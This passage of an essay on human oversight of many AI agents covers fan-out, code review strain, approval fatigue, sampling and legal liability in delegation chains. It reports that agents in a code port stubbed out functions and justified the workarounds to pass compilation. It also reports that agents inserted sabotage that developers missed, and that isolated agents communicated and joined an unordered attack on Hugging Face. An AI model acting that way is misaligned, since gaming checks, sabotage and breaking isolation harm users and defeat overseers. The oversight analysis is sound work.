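Nine is an upper bound because it assumes that Ana can switch between agents instantly. Crandall and colleagues note that an operator who returns to a robot first has to work out what state it is in, and that its performance may keep falling in the meantime. If working out an agent's state takes Ana three minutes, a five-minute intervention becomes eight minutes and the fan-out drops from nine to six.

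The formula also assumes that the agents need Ana one after another, at regular intervals. If the 40 minutes and five minutes are only averages, and the times vary randomly with exponential distributions, an agent in a team of nine waits more than nine minutes on average before she gets to it. In a team of five, it waits about three. The wait only wastes time if the agent stops until she answers, but it can do harm if the agent carries on with a wrong guess.

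People are also poor judges of how long they can leave a robot alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. The bigger the gap, the further the actual fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate, falls below the theoretical one. In the study's experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated actual fan-out.

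In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at their own research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight of the developers usually ran three agents. None had run more than eight in their ordinary set-up, though one also sent small, isolated tasks to 20 agents in the cloud. Another, who ran five or six, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

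Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which one needs attention. In a test with 16 developers on short tasks, people using it completed 63% more tasks in the same time and supervised one more agent at peak. But neither their sense of control nor their sense of success in redirecting the agents improved significantly. A good dashboard seems to help people keep more agents busy without putting people more in charge of them.

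This points to a limit of fan-out, which counts the agents that a person can keep working. An agent that never gets stuck has an unlimited neglect time, so by the formula Ana could run any number of them. But D booked the hotel with the steps without ever getting stuck. Olsen and Goodrich saw a similar problem with robots, which could move towards a target at full speed while heading into a dead end. The operators often spotted the dead end first and stepped in, but Ana has no map of the whole offsite that would show her one.

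### Seventy-two seconds an hour

An overseer working without breaks has at most 72 seconds per hour for each of 50 agents running at once, enough time for an average adult to read about 290 words. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words of output for a single task, which would take over 13 minutes to read. They also cite measurements of coding agents that produce text six to nine times as fast as people read. Someone reading everything would therefore fall behind even one of these agents if it ran without pausing.

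To oversee 50 agents that each need five minutes of help at a time, a person would have to be able to leave each one alone for 245 minutes, or just over four hours. Agents can now take on tasks of that length, but not necessarily unattended. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those few days can't be used in the fan-out formula because they measure the researcher's working time, not how long the system can be left alone (its neglect time).

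A popular benchmark measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human professional would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that the time horizon isn't how long anyone can safely leave the agent unattended. The test tasks are fairly tidy, and a 50% success rate is too low for many real uses.

### A million lines in eleven days

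The best-documented case of one person directing many agents is a software project from May 2026. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days with agents running on an Anthropic model. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral witness. But Willison (2026), a software developer, inspected his copy of Claude Code in July and found signs that it was already running the Rust version of Bun.

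Sumner used about 50 workflows, which are loops in which agents write, review and correct code. At most four ran at once, with 16 agents each, or about 64 agents in total. He supervised the workflows rather than the individual agents, which gave him 15 minutes per hour for each workflow, compared with 56 seconds for each agent. When he saw a recurring fault in the output, he had the instructions changed instead of correcting the code by hand. At one stage, agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours the agents had stopped doing both.

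He couldn't have read everything. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, and Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a person who concentrates reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. At that speed, one reading takes between 420 and 840 hours, while 11 days have only 264. Sumner read many parts side by side with the old code and relied on other checks for the rest:

- Bun already had a large set of tests, written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. They make over a million separate checks on each of the three platforms for which he gives figures. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed, and he made sure that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.
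- At least two other agents reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong.
- The old program showed what the new one should do. Before the main run, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and then tried them on three of the 1,448 files.

The tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that used to work and then broke, all since fixed. One appeared only in the release build, because Rust leaves out a certain kind of check there and a necessary step was inside one of those checks. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

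One expert can evidently get good work out of 64 agents if there's a detailed standard to check their work against. But this standard took years to build, and Sumner could tell that a long comment was a bad sign because he wrote the first version of Bun himself. Ana has no large set of tests for a good offsite, and no earlier offsite that the new one has to match.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

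At most companies that use coding agents, a colleague still reviews each proposed change, called a pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this routine at a software company whose technical director had asked the engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

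| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more than before, which the percentages don't show. Multiplying the percentages by the growth in volume implies that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. But the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

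The share of code changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and authors weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. The setting was also favourable, with an unlimited budget for AI tools.

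Review also seems limited in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who had written little of a project's code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which people who got involved were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code.

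AI-written code seems to take at least as long to review, so reviewers can't make up the difference by working faster. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, after accounting for their size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* mentions an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so the delay they measured may have another cause, such as longer discussion.

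### Approval fatigue

A person can approve each step beforehand instead of reviewing finished work. Claude Code asks for permission before every action unless the user changes the settings. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. The share is over 40% among people with 750 sessions or more, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. The median run lasts 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

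Experienced users approve fewer steps individually and interrupt more often. They may have moved from signing off each step to watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could well be better oversight. They may also have grown tired of being asked. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reprinted by The Greek Courier, mentions a third possibility, that people adjust the default settings to their preferences as they learn the product. Counts of approvals and interruptions can't show which explanation is right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants described staying active in a session without really thinking about what the AI had produced.

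Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without checking them properly because nearly all of them are fine. If one request in 500 is harmful and a proper check takes 30 seconds, Ana spends more than four hours checking for every harmful request she finds, and she learns from the other 499 that "yes" is the right answer. Warnings don't fully solve the problem. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which a coding agent inserted sabotage into the work of over 100 developers, and 94% didn't notice. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alert.

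Deliberate friction slows approval so that the person has to think. The software might impose a short wait, or ask a question that only someone who has looked at the evidence can answer. Before paying the €8,000 deposit, it could ask Ana which entrance her colleague will use. She'd have to open the hotel's plan to answer, and would see the steps. Friction is worth having on only a handful of decisions, because twenty seconds on each of 500 requests would add up to almost three hours, and people would soon find a way to answer without looking.

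A company can also test whether its approvers are paying attention. Airport security services add images of weapons to the X-rays their screeners see, and count how many the screeners catch. The company could similarly plant a few flawed requests among an agent's real ones, as long as the software blocks any that an approver accepts.

### Which questions should reach the person

If friction only works on a few decisions, those decisions have to be selected somehow. Under escalation by risk, agents handle routine steps alone and refer the rest to a person. Perhaps 25 of those 500 requests involve spending more than €1,000, doing something that can't be undone or revealing something private. At two minutes each, Ana could examine these 25 in 50 minutes, a fifth of the time a quick check of all 500 would take.

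Ordinary code should apply such rules, because experiments by Ji and colleagues showed that agents' own assessments of danger are unreliable. A rule based on amounts and types of action will still miss some problems, such as a booking for a €40 taxi that can't take a wheelchair.

Escalation gets harder when many agents share one person. In the earlier rule for when an agent should ask, $c$ mostly measured the time Ana spent on a question. With ten agents waiting, three minutes spent on one question delay the nine others by three minutes each, so $c$ must also include 27 minutes of waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this mathematically and finds that when the person's time is scarce, agents should search longer for the answer themselves and ask less. They should also keep working after they've asked, and withdraw a question once they've found the answer.

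In that model, adding a task can reverse the order in which the person should answer two others, so agents can't rank their questions separately. The paper recommends a central coordinator that charges each question for the attention it uses. This makes sense, but in Ana's case the coordinator would be A. It would choose what she hears about first and what can wait until after the deposit, which would give it much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Ana should at least be able to see the questions that A has held back or answered for her.

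### Keeping the ability to judge

All this assumes that Ana can judge what reaches her. Research on factories and aircraft called this assumption into question long before language models existed. When a machine takes over routine work, the operator handles only the rare cases it can't, which tend to be the hardest. But routine work keeps people skilled and aware of what is happening, so operators of better machines are less prepared when those machines fail.

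The evidence on AI agents is still thin, and much of it is people's own impressions. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Another began checking more carefully only after an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that sustained reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to check it, and that these skills remain concentrated among experienced developers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. No one knows how well these users will spot subtle mistakes in five years.

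Beginners may be worse off than experts, since they could be supervising work they have never done. Sumner knew which parts of Bun were delicate because he had spent years repairing them. Someone who joins his team now will have fewer chances to learn that.

Doing some of the work by hand would help. If Ana's office manager booked one trip in ten without an agent, the company would keep someone who knows to ask about the entrance. It could also regularly compare the manager's bookings with the agents'. But those trips would take longer to arrange, and people tend to drop this kind of rule in a busy month.

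### Letting AI do the checking

One response to these limits is to have AI read and check the work for Ana, so she doesn't have to do it all herself. One task for each of 50 agents might produce 160,000 words, which would take her about 11 hours to read. Reading a 100-word summary of each task would take 21 minutes. In the Bun project, the reviewing agents found serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, and probably no human could have reviewed so much so quickly.

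But a 100-word summary leaves out 97% of the text, and its writer chooses what to omit. If A didn't think the steps mattered when it chose the hotel, it has no reason to mention them. A separate checking agent is better, though it may miss the same things as the first, and its approval has the same weakness as B's attestations for C. Sumner's reviewers were also Claude. Hiding the author's reasoning from them prevented that reasoning from influencing them, but couldn't give them knowledge that the model lacks.

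The person still has to verify some things herself. Only she can confirm that the checkers are testing for what she wants, which takes little time because she reads a list of criteria, not the work itself. For an irreversible step, she should be able to get from the summary to the evidence, such as a photo of the hotel's front door, in a click or two. Long and colleagues similarly conclude that coding tools should combine an overview with a quick way back to the details.

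She also needs to estimate how often the checkers are wrong, which she can do with a random sample. If she picks 60 finished bookings at random, examines them properly and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 are wrong. With 300, she can be equally confident that fewer than one in 100 are wrong. She needs a sample of about the same size whether there are a thousand bookings or a million. This is probably the strongest argument that one person can oversee a very large network.

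Sampling works only for fairly common mistakes. To be equally confident that a disaster happens in fewer than one case in 10,000, the overseer would need to check about 30,000 sampled tasks without finding one. She must also choose the sample herself or use software that the agents can't influence, and she must be able to recognise a mistake when she sees one. A sample of finished tasks also doesn't show what else the agents did.

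OpenAI had that last problem in July 2026, while testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack that nobody had ordered on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its August report, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

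At ten seconds each, the messages alone would have taken one person almost five working weeks to read. Software could have scanned them within minutes, but somebody would first have had to suspect that isolated agents were talking to each other. OpenAI employs some of the world's leading experts on these systems and could have shut the agents down at any time if it had known there was a reason to. Someone like Ana would be even slower to notice. She is better protected by limits that take effect whether or not she's watching, such as credentials that expire within minutes or a cap on the number of agents.

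## Who is bound and who answers when something goes wrong

Spending limits can keep a loss small, but someone still has to bear it. Suppose D has paid the €8,000 deposit to the hotel with six steps at its front door, and nobody notices until Ana's colleague arrives in a wheelchair. Ana then needs to know whether she has to honour the booking, whether anyone will repay the €8,000, whether anyone did wrong, and who can tell her colleague how it happened.

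The person who has to pay for a mistake may not be the one who is to blame or the one who can explain it. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents may pay for it without deserving any blame, and only the child can explain what happened. In a delegation chain, the hotel may be entitled to keep Ana's money, a company may owe her compensation even though it was careful, and the only engineer who understands the mistake may owe her nothing. Answerability, the fifth condition, requires an identifiable person to answer for each part of the work, but "answer for" can mean being bound by the contract, paying compensation, taking the blame or explaining what happened.

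### Contracts that no person has read

Two programs can make a binding contract without anybody reading it. In the United States, the rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14 of Minnesota's version, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated Transactions*).

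A contract normally requires both sides to intend it, but a program has no intentions. The official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* attribute the intention to the programming and use of the machine. They treat an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. If a company's computer orders more stock when supplies run low, the order is the company's own act, just as if an employee had typed it. The comments also anticipate programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

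Their rule on errors is less helpful to someone like Ana. Under section 10, a person who types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from a seller's machine can cancel the order if the machine gave no chance to correct the error. The buyer must report the error promptly, return the goods as the seller reasonably asks and not have benefited from them. But this protection covers only a person's own mistakes. If Ana's agent orders 1,000 by mistake, she has to rely on an error-checking procedure that she and the seller agreed on, or on the ordinary law of mistake. Sellers can also avoid the rule by showing a confirmation screen, which is little help to Ana if her agent clicks "confirm" for her.

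An American statute is unlikely to govern a booking in Lisbon. A more international set of rules comes from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, which adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. It explicitly covers systems whose output is unpredictable, as that of language models often is. Four of its articles matter here:

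- Article 5: a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did.
- Article 7: the parties can agree on whose act an automated action is. Otherwise it is the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
- Article 8, which is optional: the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.
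- Article 10: a party can't excuse breaking a rule merely by pointing out that it used an automated system.

In a chain, it isn't obvious who "uses" D. UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) suggests looking for the person with the strongest link to the action by asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The broker probably deployed D and chose its settings, while Ana gets the hotel. UNCITRAL adds that the user may be acting for someone else, and that article 7 doesn't change agency law. So the payment could be the broker's act and still bind Ana, if the broker had authority to act for her. Article 7 also doesn't determine who pays for any harm.

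Ana probably could not get out of the booking under article 8, because the hotel had no reason to think that she minded steps. The article covers mistakes that are obvious to the other party, such as if D had booked 400 rooms for a group of 40. Most of the mistakes in Ana's story look like ordinary bookings.

Businesses can also write their own rules, since their agreement overrides articles 7 and 8. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute (ELI) had not adopted the draft when they circulated it in May. A clause that lets either side cancel within 24 hours if its agent has ignored a recorded instruction would help Ana more than article 8, though the hotel would have to agree to it.

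### A price 250 times too high

The best-known court case about software that makes contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In 2017, a fault in Quoine's software cut off the normal flow of prices. B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set for such situations, and sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

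Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake. A contract sometimes doesn't bind a party that was mistaken about an important term if the other side knew of the mistake. According to Asia Law Network, the majority found that the buyers had been wrong about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract. It was up to Quoine to set limits that would have blocked trades at such prices.

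The court also had to decide when a program's owner counts as knowing about a mistake if no person was present at the sale, and it looked to the programmer's state of mind. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of this. The trial court had considered his state of mind only at the time he wrote the software. The appeal judges considered the whole period until the contract was formed, so a programmer who discovers the problem later and leaves the program running can't rely on having been innocent at the start.

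B2C2 won by a majority of four judges, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The judges applied a test for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A programmer who writes a fallback price into such a program has chosen that price. Nobody chose Ana's hotel in that way. Ana wrote only one sentence, the developer of D's model has never heard of the offsite, and the broker's engineers may know only that D tends to skip access checks.

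UNCITRAL considered adding a rule about whose state of mind counts when a system acts without review, but left the matter to judges because national laws differ so much. If a court extended the Singapore approach to language models, when a company learned of a fault could matter more than what anyone had in mind when building the system. A broker that got three complaints about steps in March and left D unchanged would find it hard to claim in April that it didn't know about the problem.

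### Why D is not a sub-agent in law

Agency law has long had rules for human agents who delegate work. An agent needs the principal's permission to appoint a sub-agent, and is then responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that under the Restatement, the American summary of agency law, sub-agents must also be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of the appointing agent's.

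D can do neither, since it has no assets and its developer's instructions override its users'. Only the companies behind the software can take on these roles. The company that runs A and B (the "assistant company") could be Ana's agent, and the broker could be a sub-agent if it agreed to act for her. If the broker only sells bookings, it must do what its contract promises, but it has no duty to prefer the hotel on the quiet square to the one that pays it more.

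Another idea is to treat D like an employee of the company that runs it. Employers answer for wrongs that their employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employers themselves did nothing wrong. Courts decide what falls within that scope partly by asking whether the employee was pursuing a private purpose. The kind of job can matter too, so getting drunk during working hours can count as part of a sailor's job but not of a lorry driver's. These distinctions don't help much with an AI agent, which has no time off and no private purposes. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that everything the software does should count as within its job, and that the provider should answer for all of it. Some scholars would rather use the employment analogy to limit a provider's liability for acts that the provider couldn't have foreseen.

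Providers can limit it more simply through their terms of service. But some professions have duties that no contract can remove. In California, for instance, anyone who represents performers needs a licence and may not split fees with the employers. Most of the work that AI agents do, such as managing email or writing sales messages, has no such rules.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that courts look at the contract and the degree of control to decide whether someone is an employee or an independent contractor. Whoever hires a contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs. Ana might therefore be better off legally if she interfered less, which is the opposite of what the five conditions require.

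People can, however, be liable for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising whoever works for them. It is unclear how much supervision courts should expect from someone like Ana, who has 72 seconds an hour for each agent. The duty must require some supervision to mean anything, but she couldn't use agents at all if she had to read everything. A workable standard might require her to set limits, check a sample and react to warnings.

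### Following €8,000 back to Ana

For payments between the companies, Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the contracts. Whoever takes on a task answers for all of it and can't escape by blaming a subcontractor. Nobody has a claim against a company further down with which they have no contract. The deposit would come back to Ana in three steps:

1. Ana claims €8,000 from the assistant company.
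2. The assistant company claims €8,000 from the broker.
3. The broker claims €8,000 from the company that owns D.

A claim requires a broken promise. If no contract required step-free access, all three companies kept their promises and Ana bears the whole loss. If the broker's contract required a level route but C told D only to look for a lift, the broker is the last company anyone can claim against. The table covers the case where every contract required a level route and D ignored that requirement.

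| Situation | Where the loss ends up |
|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | D's owner pays €8,000 |
| D's owner is bankrupt or nobody can identify it | The broker bears €8,000 |
| The broker is bankrupt and its creditors get 10% of what it owes them | The assistant company recovers €800 and bears €7,200 |
| The assistant company's terms limit its liability to €240 | Ana bears €7,760 |
| The assistant company is bankrupt and pays nothing | Ana bears €8,000 |

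When a company can't pay, the loss stays with whoever hired it. In the third row, D's owner may be able to pay, but the assistant company has no contract with that owner. The bankrupt broker's administrator can collect the €8,000 from D's owner and divide it among all the broker's creditors.

The €240 limit may also help the companies further down the chain. The assistant company has lost only €240, so in many cases it could claim only that much from the broker. D's owner might therefore pay only 3% of the €8,000 loss it caused.

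If a court treats A and B as Ana's tools, the contract with the broker is hers. She could then claim directly from the broker without going through the assistant company. But she would depend on the broker being able to pay, and she would owe the broker whatever B had promised in her name.

If Ana can't find out who owns D, she is no better off than if the owner were bankrupt. D may have a valid key and a perfect record of its actions, but Ana still needs a person or company to sue. This is a good reason to refuse work from any agent whose credentials don't name a responsible company. Even when the owner is known, suing may not be worthwhile. If a foreign lawsuit would cost Ana €5,000 that she can't recover, and she has a 60% chance of winning €8,000, she would lose €200 on average by suing.

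### Firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues accept that a user can't reasonably audit an agent several hand-overs away. They suggest "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for renewed authority. In practice, the agent's operator would be the one accepting that liability.

A firebreak is worth more in a longer chain. Suppose each company has a chance $q$ of being bankrupt or untraceable when Ana needs its money. If the assistant company promises only to pass on what it recovers, and the same goes for every company below it, all $k$ companies have to be able to pay. Ana's chance of getting her money back is

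$$(1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.05$, the chance is 86% for three companies and 60% for ten. If the assistant company accepts full liability, it is 95% however many companies there are.

The assistant company would be acting as an insurer and would charge for it. If one booking in 100 led to a loss of €8,000, and the company recovered half of that from brokers, the cost would be €40 per booking. The company would also have a reason to avoid brokers that cause trouble. But the promise depends on the company having the money to pay, so a small operator would need a bond or insurance. Tomašev and colleagues want insurers to cover losses that other safeguards don't prevent.

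Gabison and Xian object that if only the orchestrator is liable, nobody has a reason to improve the sub-agents. The assistant company should therefore pay Ana in full and then be able to claim from the broker. The proposal calls the operator's liability "non-transitive", which might rule out such a claim. Ana would still be paid, but a careless broker would owe nothing.

Just before an irreversible payment, it is better for the assistant to stop and ask Ana, but her answer can also shift the loss to her. Once she has tapped "approve", the assistant company can argue that booking the hotel was her decision. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers could require users to approve actions after the fact, so they can present harmful results as the user's own choice.

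It would be fairer to treat an approval as covering only what the person could see. If the screen showed the price, the dates and the words "nobody has checked the entrance", Ana has accepted that risk. If it showed only the price and the dates, the assistant company should still answer for the steps.

### Proving who dropped the requirement

All these claims depend on evidence of what each agent asked for. C's owner may insist that B never mentioned a level route. Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. One way to build it is for every order to include a short code, called a digest, calculated from the text of the order above it. If C's order to D contains the digest of B's order to C, the broker can't later pass off a different order as B's, because the digest wouldn't match. If each order is also signed, anyone can follow the chain from D back to Ana's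 sentence and see where the request for a level route became a request for a lift.

Such a record shows who dropped the requirement, but not whether dropping it broke a contract or who should pay. Two researchers at the company Evolutionairy AI have designed a system for this part of the problem. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, separate six questions, which would look like this for the deposit:

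| Question | Ana's deposit |
|---|---|
| Was the agent allowed to act? | Yes, the payment was within its limits |
| What did it do? | It paid €8,000 to the hotel |
| Did that meet the obligation? | Not if the obligation included a level route |
| Who caused the failure? | Whoever dropped or ignored the requirement |
| What loss followed? | €8,000, and a colleague who can't get in |
| What happens now? | A refund, a penalty or a lower reputation |

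Payment systems and escrow can carry out a decision about the money, but someone has to make it first. RAILS is meant to do this in several steps. The parties sign a precise version of the obligation before work starts. Evidence then goes into a sealed file, with each item labelled by type. Several checkers, which can be programs or people, give a verdict and declare which evidence they relied on. A significant payment can go ahead only if that evidence meets a minimum standard the parties chose at the start. For example, they could require a signed statement from the hotel and rule out D's own report. Decisions stay provisional until the appeal period ends.

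De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe the minimum standard as a guarantee anyone can test against the specification. It guarantees the type of evidence but not a correct verdict. The hotel could still sign a false statement, and the obligation that everyone signs could still omit step-free access. As vendors, De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan have a stake in the idea that commerce between agents can't grow without such a system.

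### What current law adds

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so the injured person still has to prove their case. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that another company in the chain was to blame.

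The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes producers strictly liable, so injured people don't have to prove carelessness. They don't need a contract with the producer either, so they can claim directly even when a chain of contracts separates them. For example, if a care robot gave a patient the wrong medicine because of a software defect, she could claim from the manufacturer. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so Ana couldn't use it to recover her €8,000.

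American lawyers disagree about whether to treat AI agents as products. Gabison and Xian note that product liability is strict and can reach anyone in the supply chain, while a service provider is usually liable only for failing to take reasonable care. Software has features of both products and services. Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, so liability would depend on whether the provider was careless. Other scholars prefer product liability because an AI agent can't consent to working for anyone. Under that approach, an agent's greater autonomy would not make it harder to claim compensation for the harm it causes.

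The EU's AI Act deals with oversight before anything goes wrong. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Booking hotels is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Ana will probably have to rely on contracts and ordinary consumer or commercial law.

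### Blame when nobody seems to deserve it

People usually blame someone who knew, or should have known, what would happen and could have prevented it. With software that learns, perhaps nobody fits this description. The developer couldn't predict which hotel D would choose, Ana couldn't control the choice, and D isn't the kind of thing that can deserve blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

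The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Even if nobody could have foreseen this booking, somebody may have foreseen others like it. An engineer who knew that D skips access checks but still let it make non-refundable payments can be to blame for that earlier decision, as in the case of the drunk driver. A gap remains only if everyone took reasonable care and the harm still happened.

A different problem, known as the problem of many hands, arises when many people each contribute a little to a failure. Large organisations had it long before computers. Suppose five people could each have made an independent check with a 30% chance of catching the mistake about the steps, and none of them did. Each can truthfully say that their check would probably have missed it, so no single omission looks serious. But all five checks together would have had an 83% chance of catching it.

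AI adds more people and companies whose work contributes to the result. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists sellers of training data, companies that train and host models, and developers who build applications around them. Some may not know how others have used their work. Without internal logs, an outsider can't tell whether a harmful result came from too little testing, a risk that someone knowingly took, or a deliberate trade-off to prevent a worse harm. The moral judgment would differ in each case.

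Blame can also go to the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against giving experts a place in a delegation chain only to absorb liability, with no meaningful control.

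Ana's office manager could easily end up in this position. Suppose he has to approve 500 requests in a day, with a few seconds for each and no plan of the hotel. After the offsite, his name is the only human one next to the payment. He did approve it, and a careful person might have asked about the entrance. But whoever designed his job made careful checking impossible, and that person's name isn't in the log. To assign blame fairly, a company should compare what it expected of him with the time, information and authority it gave him.

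### What money leaves unsettled

A common reply to the responsibility gap is that compensation doesn't require anyone to deserve blame. Under strict liability, the company that runs an agent pays for the harm it causes, even if the company was careful. *Agents Aren't Agents* mentions proposals of this kind, along with milder ones that would make the company prove it wasn't at fault. The company earns money from the agent, can spread the cost over its customers and is better placed than Ana to prevent the next mistake.

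This does seem to close the gap in compensation, at least where the law covers the type of loss and the company can pay. It also makes the moral crumple zone less useful to the company, which has to pay whether or not it can find an employee to blame.

But a company that pays may still have no reason to change. Suppose the broker causes four losses of €8,000 a year, and properly checking hotel entrances would cost €50,000. Paying €32,000 is cheaper, so the broker keeps sending wheelchair users to hotels they can't enter. The calculation leaves out most of the harm, because Ana's colleague gets no compensation, or too little, for sitting outside while everyone else has dinner. Blame seems appropriate even if the broker pays every invoice, since somebody there knew about the problem and decided not to fix it.

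But some harms are nobody's fault. If Ana asked about access, the broker got written confirmation and the hotel's only ramp collapsed the day before, anyone blamed would probably be a scapegoat. Her colleague could still reasonably expect to hear what happened and what will be different next time, because people can owe an explanation even when they did nothing wrong.

Explaining what happened requires records and someone who can interpret them. The Model Law leaves disclosure duties to other laws. In its guide, UNCITRAL cites operation logs and malfunction reports as examples of useful information, but concedes that the parties to a contract may not have access to them when someone else runs the system.

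Liability can make explanations harder to get. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that companies under legal pressure may throw logs away, or split a system between several firms and countries so that no one holds the full record. Presuming a company is at fault unless its logs show otherwise would give it a reason to keep them. Strict liability alone doesn't, because the company must pay with or without logs and may prefer that nobody finds out how often the same thing has happened.

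After OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, detailed reports took about five more weeks to appear, even though one company ran all the agents and had the means to investigate. In Ana's chain, the records are divided among the assistant company, the broker, D's owner and the hotel. Only the assistant company has a contract with her, so it is the natural one to collect the records and give her a single account.

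Ana owes her colleague an explanation too. She chose to hand over the booking, and if she never asked her staff about access, she must answer for that herself. She depends on the companies to explain the rest, so her contract with the assistant company should entitle her to the record of every hand-over as well as to compensation.

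## Whether companies and governments show that long chains can be controlled

Ana's position is less unusual than it looks. Anyone with a pension probably owns tiny parts of hundreds of companies and couldn't say what most of them did last week. A health minister answers for hospitals whose staff she has mostly never met. Few people conclude from this that shareholders don't own companies or that ministers don't run departments. That suggests an argument, probably the strongest there is, that people can stay in charge of AI agents:

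1. Shareholders, voters and ministers direct organisations whose work they can't follow.
2. They are still principals in a meaningful sense.
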